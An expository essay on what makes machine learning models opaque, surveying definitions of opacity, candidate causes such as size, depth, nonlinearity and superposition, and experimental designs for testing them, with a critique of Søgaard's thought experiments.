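# Sources of opacity in machine learning models and how to test candidate causes

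## What opacity means and which properties are blamed for it

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as the name of an animal or a credit score. Many models are opaque, meaning that competent people with full access to the model cannot say why it gives the outputs it does or how the fitting process produced it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to define opacity and what causes it. The cause matters in practice because engineers who want a model they can understand need to know which of its properties to change.

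Restricted access cannot fully explain opacity. Kimi K3, a model for text, images and video from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, contains 2.8 trillion numbers, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company had put all of them online for anyone to download. Reading every number would still not explain why the model answered a particular question as it did. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes the same situation for large neural networks in general. People can inspect every number, yet the network's logic is "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that they cannot in general translate the arithmetic into statements about the things the model is supposed to describe.

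### How the models work

The numbers that training sets are the model's parameters. In a neural network most of them are weights, each of which fixes the strength of one connection between two neurons. A neuron here is a small function. As Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define it, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function σ. With two inputs, that is

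output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 1 then give a sum of 0.5, which the neuron outputs unchanged. Inputs of 0 and 1 give −1.5, so the neuron outputs zero.

A layer is a group of neurons that operate in parallel, and each layer takes its inputs from the previous one. Depth is the number of layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93.

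Activation functions matter because they make the network nonlinear. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = cf(x) for any constant c. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and each input contributes separately to the total. ReLU breaks the first condition because f(1) + f(−1) is 1, while f(1 − 1) is 0. Without a nonlinear activation function, extra layers would not let a network compute anything more, since a chain of linear functions is itself linear.

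Training requires a measure of the model's error, called the loss, such as the square of the difference between the model's output and the right answer. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights, calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model has a single weight, f(x) = wx, with w = 1, and the only training example has x = 2 and a right answer of 6. The model outputs 2, so the loss is 4² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −2 × 2 × (6 − 2) = −16, so increasing w slightly lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. For a large network, the computer updates all the weights at once and repeats the process many times, usually on small random batches of examples.

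Discussions of opacity often contrast opaque models with two simpler kinds, decision trees and linear classifiers. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input, with a prediction at the end of each branch. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a branch point that picks out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes according to whether the total passes a threshold. The American credit-scoring company FICO builds its scores with logistic regression, a model of this kind, and Lipton notes that the company cites interpretability as a reason.

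### What counts as opacity

Some obstacles to understanding a model are not properties of the model itself. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise Burrell's influential 2016 list of three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque through secrecy because its owner does not let outsiders inspect it, though its documentation suggests that the calculation is not especially complicated. Disclosure would remove opacity due to secrecy, and teaching would remove opacity due to illiteracy, but neither would help with Kimi K3. For this reason, Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and keeps only the opacity that "vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators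 and users". "Opacity" has that narrower sense from here on.

Definitions of opacity usually start from work on computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is. Both definitions tie opacity to a particular observer, which will cause some problems later. Humphreys had in mind computations so fast and complex that no group of people could reproduce them in practice. Creel reasonably replies that speed is irrelevant, since even a trivial calculation runs too fast for anyone to follow live, and a person can still examine it afterwards.

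A harder problem is what counts as an "element". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that a computation can be divided into pieces of any size. If the pieces are large, there are few of them and a scientist may well know what each one produced, so the process is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The same dilemma arises for a neural network, where the pieces could be 93 layers or trillions of multiplications. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is vaguer than Humphreys's, but it allows one model to be more opaque than another, and experiments on the causes of opacity need such differences to measure.

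"Understanding a model" can also mean several things, and Lipton separates three. The most demanding is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once, or at least work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. A person could follow one prediction through a decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions along every branch, but could not take in the whole tree, which has more than a million endpoints. Whether that tree is simulatable therefore depends on whether one counts the size of the model or the work per prediction.

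Decomposability requires that each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) have an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns against taking the weights of a linear classifier at face value, even though each one seems to express how strongly an input counts for or against an outcome. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. An explanation of that weight would be wrong if it ignored the other inputs.

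Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how the training methods for deep networks worked or could guarantee that they would succeed on a new problem.

Lipton's scheme is still in use, though not always with the same meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three labels but describes algorithmic transparency as how open the mathematical process is from input to output. Kimi K3 would seem to be transparent in that sense, since anyone with the hardware can inspect every step. Creel had already noticed that computer scientists apply the term to both the learning algorithm and the model it produces. A claim that some property makes models "less transparent" is hard to assess without knowing which of the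 two its author means.

### Opacity of inference and opacity of training

In their survey of the debate, Doboszewski and Elder record a distinction between inference opacity and training opacity. A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say why, in general, it turns a given input into a given output. It has training opacity when experts cannot say how the training data and procedure produced its parameters.

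Particle physics offers an example of inference opacity. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedures discard all but about 100 of them. Creel describes how physicists there considered using deep neural networks for the sorting, which are faster than the older procedures. But nobody could reconstruct why such a network had saved one collision and discarded another. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare" because they would be unable to check the rule that decided which data they saw.

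OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of training opacity. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The habit was stronger in GPT-5.4, a few months later, and staff noticed that it was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. The habit had also spread to answers given without that personality, and training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause.

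OpenAI had the data, the reward signals and the weights, but still could not say at first where a verbal tic came from. This is limited evidence of opacity, because some of the delay was due to inattention, as the early numbers did not look alarming, and the search eventually succeeded. But the search explained only one habit of vocabulary, while training opacity in the full sense concerns the parameters themselves.

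Usage varies here too. Stein and Raidl use "prediction opacity" to mean roughly what this report calls inference opacity. Their "learning opacity" is broader than training opacity. It covers any failure to understand how the weights change during training, including puzzles such as grokking, where a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned to fit its training examples.

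### The candidate causes

Doboszewski and Elder note that there is still debate about which features of deep networks are sufficient to make them opaque, and in what sense. These are the main candidates, with the reason each one is plausible:

- Number of parameters. Nobody can keep millions of numbers in mind at once, let alone trillions.
- Depth. Whatever an early layer computes reaches the output only after every later layer has transformed it, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that deep models tend to be too complicated for anyone to comprehend because they are "highly recursive".
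- Nonlinearity. In a nonlinear model the effect of one input can depend on the values of all the others, so a reader cannot explain an output by adding up separate contributions.
- Continuous values. People seem to reason more easily about yes-or-no conditions than about quantities that can take any value, and a typical network passes such quantities along at every step.
- Internal variables without a given meaning. A person can read the question at each branch of a decision tree, whereas the computer constructs a network's internal representations itself, a point of Humphreys's that Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, takes up.
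- Concepts shared among neurons. If one concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as happens in what researchers call superposition, then studying neurons one at a time will not reveal what any of them stands for.
- Order-dependent training. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left behind, so the same examples in a different order can produce different parameters, and the finished model contains no record of the order.
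- Complexity of the task. There may be no short rule for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, in which case any model that does it well has to be complicated.

Of these properties, order-dependence belongs to the training procedure and complexity to the task, while the other six belong to the finished network. They also tend to occur together. An engineer who adds layers to a network normally adds parameters as well, and the extra depth achieves nothing unless the activation functions are nonlinear. Harder tasks usually require larger models. Kimi K3 is enormous and deep, and it performs a very wide range of difficult tasks, so its opacity alone is not evidence for blaming one of these properties over another.

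## How to test whether a property causes opacity

To separate the effects of properties that usually occur together, an experimenter needs models that differ in one of them and match in the rest. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described several methods for finding causes, and two of them cover most experiments on opacity.

### Mill's methods of difference and concomitant variation

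The method of difference compares a case in which a phenomenon occurs with a case in which it does not. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, which is present only when the phenomenon occurs, then that circumstance is an effect of the phenomenon, its cause, or "a necessary part of the cause". In Mill's example, an experimenter takes a bird from its cage and plunges it into carbonic acid gas (carbon dioxide). The bird suffocates, and since nothing else has changed in those few seconds, the gas must be the cause.

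In an equivalent experiment on models, researchers would train two networks on the same examples, with the same number of layers and neurons, but give only one of them a nonlinear activation function. If experts could explain the outputs of the linear network but not those of the nonlinear one, nonlinearity would be a cause of opacity or part of one. It could be only part of a cause because a smaller nonlinear network might not be opaque.

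Mill noticed that an effect can come from the way we make a change rather than from the change itself. Suppose an engineer shrinks a trained network by deleting half of its weights. The deletion also damages the network, so people may find it easier to understand because it does less, not because it is smaller.

The method of concomitant variation tests circumstances that nobody can remove entirely. Mill's example is heat. Every body contains some, so nobody can compare a warm body with one that has no heat, but an experimenter can warm a body further and watch it expand. Model size cannot be removed either, because a model with no parameters could not learn. An experimenter can still train networks with one million, ten million and a hundred million parameters and check whether people understand them less well as size increases.

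Two quantities can also rise together because a third affects both, which statisticians call confounding. Large commercial models tend to be newer than small ones, use more training data and perform harder tasks, so any of these differences could explain a correlation between size and opacity among released models. For this reason, Mill wanted the experimenter to deliberately vary one factor and keep everything else constant.

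### Sufficient, necessary and contributing causes

The statement that size causes opacity could mean several things:

- Size is sufficient for opacity. Every model that is large enough is opaque, whatever its other properties.
- Size is necessary for opacity. No small model is opaque.
- Size contributes to opacity. In at least some models, a change in size alone changes how opaque the model is.
- Size merely accompanies opacity. Opaque models are usually large, but changing their size alone would make no difference.

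In an addition test, researchers start with a transparent model, add the property and check whether the model becomes opaque. This helps show whether the property is sufficient for opacity, and philosophers can do it as a thought experiment, for instance with a small decision tree. In a removal test, researchers start with an opaque model, remove the property and check whether the model becomes transparent, which helps show whether the property is necessary. If nothing else changes, either test can show that the property contributes to opacity, even if the model becomes only somewhat more or less opaque. A correlation across finished models can't show whether a property contributes to opacity or only occurs alongside it.

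A claim that a property is sufficient or necessary for opacity covers all models, so one counterexample refutes it, but no number of successful tests can prove it. For example, one large transparent model would show that size is not sufficient, and one small opaque model would show that it is not necessary. Counterexamples are also easy to use because it does not matter how else the model differs from other models. Evidence that a property contributes to opacity requires much more careful matching between models.

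Few properties are likely to meet such strict standards, so graded versions are useful. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two. Applied to models, they are

probability of necessity = P(the model would be transparent without the property, given that it has the property and is opaque)

probability of sufficiency = P(the model would be opaque with the property, given that it lacks the property and is transparent).

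The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that 90% of deep models and 60% of shallow ones are opaque, that there is no confounding, and that extra depth never makes a model clearer. By Tian and Pearl's formulas, the probability of necessity is then (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9, or about 0.33, so about a third of the opaque deep models would have been transparent if they had been shallow. The probability of sufficiency is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.75, so depth would make three quarters of the transparent shallow models opaque.

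Without the assumption that depth never helps, the same figures only place the probability of necessity between 0.33 and 0.44 and the probability of sufficiency between 0.75 and 1. Such assumptions can be wrong. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights were exactly zero. When they widened these models without increasing the number of nonzero weights, the circuits (the parts that carry out particular tasks) became smaller. By that measure, increasing the total number of parameters made the models easier to understand.

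### Interactions

Addition and removal tests can produce very different results for the same property. In the following invented example, readers try to predict a model's output. The model is either small or large, and each of its neurons has either one meaning or several unrelated meanings. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| | Separate meanings | Mixed meanings |
|---|---|---|
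| Small model | 95% | 85% |
| Large model | 90% | 40% |

Increasing size alone lowers readers' scores from 95% to 90%, and adding mixed meanings alone lowers them from 95% to 85%. If these drops of 5 and 10 points added up, readers of a large model with mixed meanings would score 80%, but they score only 40%. The interaction is the actual score minus the predicted score, or 40 − 80 = −40 points.

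In an addition test, enlarging a model whose neurons each have one meaning lowers readers' accuracy from 95% to 90%, so size seems to matter little. In a removal test, shrinking a large model whose neurons mix meanings raises accuracy from 40% to 85%, so size seems decisive. Both results are correct because the effect of size depends on whether neurons mix meanings.

There is no good way to say how much of the total damage is due to size here, because the effect of size depends on whether meanings are mixed. Accuracy falls by 55 points in total. In addition tests, size accounts for 5 of these points and mixed meanings for 10, which leaves 40 unexplained. In removal tests, size accounts for 45 points and mixed meanings for 50, which together far exceed the total. Averaging the two results for each property gives 25 and 30, which do add up to 55, but an engineer who shrank the model would not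 gain 25 points. The gain would be 5 points if meanings are separate and 45 if they are mixed.

The choice of scale also matters. Size alone doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, which no longer seems trivial when effects are measured as ratios. Mixed meanings alone triple the rate from 5% to 15%. If these effects multiplied, the error rate with both properties would be 30%. The actual rate is 60%, so there is still an interaction on this scale, and it doubles the expected errors.

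*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses a technique that runs a network on two inputs, one that produces the behaviour of interest and one that does not, and copies internal values from one run into the other. Copying values from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that does not tests whether a part of the network is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether that part is necessary to maintain it.

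Suppose a part C becomes active only if A and B are both active. Restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still inactive, but breaking A alone stops C. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring A is enough to activate C, but breaking A has no effect because B still activates C. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also describes a case in which the contributions of A and B are summed, so each part makes the same difference whether one adds it or removes it.

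These examples concern parts of one network rather than properties of whole models, so they are only an analogy, but the same logic applies. If opacity required both size and mixed meanings, addition tests would detect neither cause and removal tests would detect both. If either property were enough by itself, removal tests would miss both, because the model would stay opaque after losing one.

This kind of substitution happens in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models in which a backup component takes over when researchers disable the one that normally does the job. In one case the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the experiment showed only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

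Biologists have long combined the two approaches by disabling genes in some experiments and adding them in others. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* argues that the two are more informative together than either is alone. Adding a gene can establish that it produces a new property, but the result might depend on the organism that received it. An addition test on a small decision tree has the same weakness, since the property might behave differently in a neural network. In neuroscience, *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus. Several studies had concluded that animals could retrieve memories without it. Researchers who relied only on those studies might never have discovered that activity in this region can be sufficient for retrieval.

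The most informative design is therefore a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the properties. Two properties at two levels each give four combinations, as in the table, but eight give 2⁸ = 256. Some of those hardly make sense, such as a network that gains from extra depth without any nonlinearity. So experimenters have to choose a few properties to vary, and they learn about interactions only among those.

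### What to hold fixed

Besides the other candidate causes, at least four things could confound a comparison. Models trained on more varied data may have more concepts to represent. A less accurate model may be simpler because it has learned less. Longer training may reorganise a network internally. And if two models give different outputs for the same inputs, people who try to understand them have different things to explain.

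Experimenters generally cannot hold training data, computation, accuracy and the learned function all fixed at once. Suppose one network has twice as many neurons as another. Each training example takes more computation in the larger network, so it trains on fewer examples if computation is equal and uses more computation if the data is equal. Its accuracy will usually differ in either case. The experimenter could stop training the larger network when its accuracy matches that of the smaller one, but this changes the data and the computation again. Even then, the networks may learn different functions, because two models that are each right 90% of the time can be wrong about different cases.

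Researchers can hold the function fixed in simple settings. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate what a model would predict for the prices of New York apartments. In a two-by-two design, the model had either two or eight input variables, and participants either saw its arithmetic or did not. After rounding, the two-variable and eight-variable models predicted the same price for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in people's performance was due to how the experimenters presented the model, not to what it predicted. The two models could still disagree about other apartments.

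Some candidate causes are hard to test while holding the function fixed. Task complexity depends largely on which function the model has to compute, so it cannot vary while the function stays the same. Nonlinearity raises a similar problem, because a linear model cannot compute the same function as a model whose output is nonlinear in its inputs. An experimenter could give a linear model nonlinear parts that cancel out, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for every x. With x = 3 this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and with x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. But a reader who spots the pattern can replace both neurons with x, and the test would reveal little about nonlinearity in networks that use it.

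### Matching on size or on loss

Tests of weight sparsity, which means that most connection weights are zero, show how much the choice of matching matters. Gao and colleagues matched models on size, keeping the total number of parameters constant while forcing more of the weights to zero. The circuits became smaller, but the models also became worse at predicting Python code. A sceptic could say that the models were easier to understand because they had learned less.

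To deal with this objection, Gao and colleagues also matched models on loss. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that predicted code about equally well, and the sparse model's circuits were still roughly 16 times smaller. Largely the same pieces of text were hard for both kinds of model, which suggests that the equal average loss did not hide different strengths. They also stopped shrinking each circuit when its performance on its task would have fallen below a fixed level. However, the models were not matched on computation, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability.

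Whether to match models on size or on loss depends on what researchers want to measure. Matching on size captures the full effect of setting weights to zero, including any reduction in ability. Matching on loss shows whether sparsity helps among equally good models, which is what an engineer with a required level of accuracy needs to know. "Size" is ambiguous, because a wide sparse model can have more parameters than a dense one but fewer nonzero ones. Researchers can also hold interpretability fixed and compare ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the results for sparse models this way, reporting that larger sparse models can be more capable than smaller ones at comparable interpretability.

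### Differences between training runs

Two networks trained in exactly the same way can still differ by chance, because the starting weights and the batches are random. A number called the seed determines both. Suppose five seeds give circuits of 40, 48, 55, 62 and 70 connections, and five more give 45, 50, 52, 58 and 60 after a change to the design. The averages are 55 and 53, so the change has made little or no difference. But an experimenter who trained only one network of each design might have seen a fall from 70 to 45 or a rise from 40 to 60.

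Testing one pair of networks on more tasks, or with more people, gives a more precise comparison of those two networks but does not show whether another pair would differ in the same way. Using the same seed for both designs can remove some of the noise, although networks of different sizes cannot start from identical weights. Seeds matter much less for linear models, such as the apartment-price regressions, because training them normally leads to a single solution.

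### How to measure interpretability

All these designs need a measure of how well people understand a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that researchers can't measure interpretability directly. They can only change factors that might influence it, such as the number of input variables, and measure outcomes it might influence, such as how well people predict the model's output. Common measures concern inference opacity, so a test of training opacity would need a different outcome, such as whether experts can predict how a change in the training data would alter the parameters.

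**People's predictions.** Participants study a model, then estimate its output for a new input. Smaller errors are taken to show better understanding. This measure is close to Lipton's idea of simulatability and has the advantage of involving actual people, but it doesn't test whether they know the reason for the output. Participants who have seen enough examples may be able to predict the output of a model whose workings they never see, just as a commuter can predict that a certain train will be late without knowing why. Someone may also understand a formula perfectly and still make mistakes in mental arithmetic. The choice of participants matters too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited members of the public, whereas opacity in the sense used here is about what experts can understand.

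**Circuit size.** Gao and colleagues devised 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of Python code should close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest part of the network that could still reach a set level of performance when every other part was frozen at its average value. The researchers counted the connections that remained and averaged the counts over the tasks. This requires no human participants, so it is practical for comparing many networks.

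Circuit size doesn't measure whether a circuit's parts make sense, so nine connections between neurons that nobody can interpret count the same as nine with an obvious meaning. Gao and colleagues call it "only a proxy", and they also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. Circuit size can also miss redundancy. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* points out that if a network can do a task in either of two ways, the smallest circuit needs to include only one of them. To explain why disabling that circuit had little effect, a researcher would have to understand the other way too.

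**Scores for machine-written descriptions.** A language model looks at inputs that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "responds to the names of rivers". Another model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on new inputs, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activity. Automating both steps makes it feasible to cover thousands of neurons. A low score may reflect a poor description rather than a neuron that is hard to interpret. A high score means the description predicts when the neuron is active, but it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Even good descriptions of every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together.

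**Computation needed to find an explanation.** Theorists choose a precise kind of explanation and work out how much computation it takes to find one. For a model that refuses a loan, the explanation might be the smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are 2³⁰ sets to consider, or about a billion, though some kinds of model allow shortcuts. This measure allows proofs about whole classes of models. It doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation, and a computer may quickly find one that is far too long for anyone to take in. Many of the proofs concern the worst case, and the models that training produces may be easier to explain.

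## Arguments that add one property to a simple model

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Søgaard uses thought experiments to run addition tests on five of the candidate causes. He concludes that size is sufficient for inference opacity, that order-dependent training is usually sufficient for training opacity, and that the other three properties are not sufficient for either kind of opacity.

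### Søgaard's test

Søgaard thinks removal tests assume that opacity has a single source. He compares an opaque network to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences would not make the book easy, so a removal test would fail to identify them as a cause. He therefore prefers addition tests, in which he adds each property "in the most natural way". A reviewer of the paper recognised this approach as Mill's method of difference.

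Tests that add one property to a simple model miss properties that cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard also judges for himself whether each modified model is opaque, without measuring anything, and often relies on what researchers usually say about models of that type.

He starts from small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. One of his trees sorts coloured blocks, putting red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1 and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. No linear classifier can do this. Suppose one gave redness a weight a and cylindrical shape a weight b, and assigned class 1 whenever the total exceeded a threshold t. Red cylinders and blue boxes would require a + b > t and 0 > t, which together give a + b > 2t. But red boxes and blue cylinders would require a ≤ t and b ≤ t, which give a + b ≤ 2t, a contradiction. The tree is therefore nonlinear, but it is still easy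 to follow.

A Naive Bayes classifier calculates the probability of each class from how common the class is and how common each observed feature is within it. It treats features as independent within a class, so it can multiply their probabilities. In Søgaard's example, the two classes are equally common. Class 1 is 90% boxes and 10% cylinders, while class 0 has equal numbers of each. (The paper gives the probability of a cylinder in class 0 as 0.1, but this is a misprint for 0.5, since the probabilities of the two shapes must add up to 1.) A box scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for class 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for class 0, so its probability of being in class 1 is 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. A cylinder scores 0.05 and 0.25, which gives about 17%. Training consists of counting, so the 90% is the proportion of boxes among the class 1 training examples, whatever order they are counted in.

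These are Søgaard's verdicts on the five properties:

| Property added | Sufficient for inference opacity? | Sufficient for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values that can vary smoothly) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality (internal variables without a given meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (order-dependent training on small batches) | No | Yes, unless training is guaranteed to converge |

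### Size and the million-parameter classifier

Søgaard argues that size makes a model opaque because human memory is limited. He adds that even comparing two networks is hard, because the ten neurons of a small layer can be reordered in more than 3.5 million ways without changing the function the network computes.

He expects many machine learning researchers to object that a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters would still be transparent, because a reader can consider each feature separately. He answers that some problems can't be solved using only a few features. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. One could explain its label for a 50-word review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, and for a 100-word review by saying that eight outweighed four. As reviews get longer, the list of relevant words eventually becomes too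 long for anyone to keep in mind.

This example doesn't vary the model's size, however. A longer review contains more evidence, but the number of parameters stays the same because it depends on the vocabulary. In the common version that uses only the words present, a classifier with a million parameters needs at most 200 word probabilities to classify a 100-word review, two for each word.

A better test would be a problem in which every feature matters every time, such as predicting a disease from 500,000 genetic variants. Nobody could survey every variant's contribution to the prediction, but the contributions add up on a logarithmic scale, so a reader can group them in any way without introducing errors and split up a group to see more detail. Suppose that, starting from even odds, variants in immune genes contribute +3.1 to the log odds of disease, variants in metabolic genes −1.2 and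 all the others +0.4. The total is +2.3, or odds of about ten to one. Each parameter also still measures how common a variant is among people with or without the disease.

In Lipton's terms, this model is no longer simulatable but is still decomposable. Zerilli draws a similar distinction in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022). A model is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if not all at once. Zerilli holds that large linear models are intelligible but not fathomable, because only practical limits such as working memory make them hard to follow.

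Søgaard's argument shows that a large enough Naive Bayes classifier is unfathomable. But that is not enough for inference opacity, since the grouped sum seems to explain, in general, why the model gives the outputs it does. His conclusion about size is therefore weaker than it looks, even for one of the two models he chose. His argument is stronger for very large decision trees, where readers would have to keep track of thousands or millions of nested conditions and could not add up separate contributions.

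According to Søgaard, size doesn't produce training opacity in either model. Anyone can check a given parameter of a Naive Bayes classifier by counting training examples, however many parameters it has.

### Continuity and nonlinearity

Small naive Bayes classifiers are transparent even though they calculate with probabilities, which are continuous. Søgaard concludes that continuity does not by itself make a model opaque. He considers the objection that probabilities are an exception because people have everyday intuitions about them. But applying a smooth S-shaped function to the output of a perceptron, a single-layer network that works as a linear classifier, turns it into a logistic regression model, which has a probabilistic reading. A decision tree that uses a person's height and age is also easy to follow, although both quantities are continuous. Søgaard's conclusion seems right for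 small models.

The argument about nonlinearity also starts with small decision trees, which are nonlinear and transparent. Søgaard then adds nonlinearity to Naive Bayes. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a product review is positive, and someone uses it to find opinionated reviews by selecting those with a very high or very low probability. The combined rule is nonlinear but easy to understand. The nonlinear functions inside networks are familiar too. ReLU resembles a simple tax system in which a new rate applies above a threshold.

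An obvious objection is that understanding one ReLU is much easier than understanding a long sequence of them. Søgaard responds with a two-step example:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, and otherwise f(x) = x

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, and otherwise g(x) = f(x).

If x is at most 15, neither condition holds and the output is x. If x is above 15 but at most 30, only the second step changes it, so the output is 4x + 3. Above 30, both steps apply, which gives 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19. Inputs of 10, 20 and 40 produce 10, 83 and 499. These steps are not strictly ReLUs, because the output jumps at 15 and 30, and a ReLU has no jumps. Three or more steps would be harder to trace, but Søgaard compares the difficulty to that of a decision tree. If a very long sequence is opaque, he attributes this to its length, which is a matter of size.

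But length has this effect only because the steps are nonlinear. If the formulas 3x + 4 and 4f(x) + 3 applied to every input, the result would always be 12x + 19, and a chain of a thousand such steps would still reduce to a single formula of the form ax + b. Each nonlinear step can double the number of cases. For example, the function that returns 2x for inputs from 0 to ½ and 2 − 2x for inputs from ½ to 1 has a graph with two straight pieces. Applying it ten times produces 1,024 pieces, and applying it twenty times produces more than a million. The result is still easy to describe because every step is the same, but a trained network usually has different weights in each layer. Because the difficulty of a long chain comes from length and nonlinearity together, there is no good reason to attribute all of it to length.

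Zerilli gives nonlinearity a larger role, arguing that linear models remain intelligible at any size, while deep networks are inscrutable because they combine nonlinear relationships with so many input features that nobody can disentangle how the inputs affect one another. Søgaard objects that a rule such as "report confidence if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2" is nonlinear and perfectly intelligible. He adds that any network can in general be translated into a decision tree, so if networks are always unintelligible, decision trees must be too.

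Zerilli doesn't claim that every nonlinear model is unintelligible, which is what the confidence rule would refute. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are nonlinear, and Zerilli lists them as intelligible. Zerilli never explains why they are intelligible, which is a gap in the account. The translation argument is also less damaging than it appears. A ReLU network with 30 neurons can have up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of active and inactive neurons, so a tree that treated each combination separately would be opaque because of its size, even though the network is small.

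### Internal variables without a given meaning

A hidden neuron has no label for what it stands for. Søgaard calls this property instrumentality and compares hidden neurons to the compound variables that scientists often use. For example, momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A small decision tree with a question about mass would be no harder to understand than one with questions about volume and density.

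Mass already has a well-known meaning, so this example doesn't really add the property. A better example would be a tree that tests whether 0.8 times a person's age minus 2.1 times their number of past loans exceeds 20. Readers can see exactly how the answer depends on the two inputs, even if they have no word for the combination. Søgaard also mentions clustering methods such as k-means, which sort examples into groups without naming them and which researchers traditionally regard as transparent. He is probably right that people can do without given meanings on a small scale.

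He again attributes the harder cases to size. In his view, people may be unable to say what a variable means if it combines many inputs in a complicated way, but only because there is too much to take in. In a footnote, Søgaard accepts that parameters can play more or less complex roles, and that a product of shifted sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of integers. He insists that only the number of waves or integers is sufficient for opacity. But if a product of ten sine waves is harder to understand than a sum of ten integers, the parameters' roles contribute to opacity even when their number is fixed.

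According to the same footnote, some problems with N inputs require 2^(N−1) + 1 parameters in a network with one hidden layer, but only a number proportional to N in a network with 2 log₂ N layers. With 16 inputs, the shallow network needs 32,769 parameters, while the far smaller deep network has eight layers. A standard example is parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs equal 1. The shallow network can use one neuron for each of the 32,768 input patterns with an odd number of ones. That is a lot of neurons, but each has an obvious meaning, so it is not clear that the larger network is more opaque.

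### Order-dependent training

Søgaard argues that the course of training makes no difference to inference opacity. The random starting weights of one network could, though it is very unlikely, exactly match the final weights of another. The two networks would then be identical, and so equally hard to understand, although only one had been trained.

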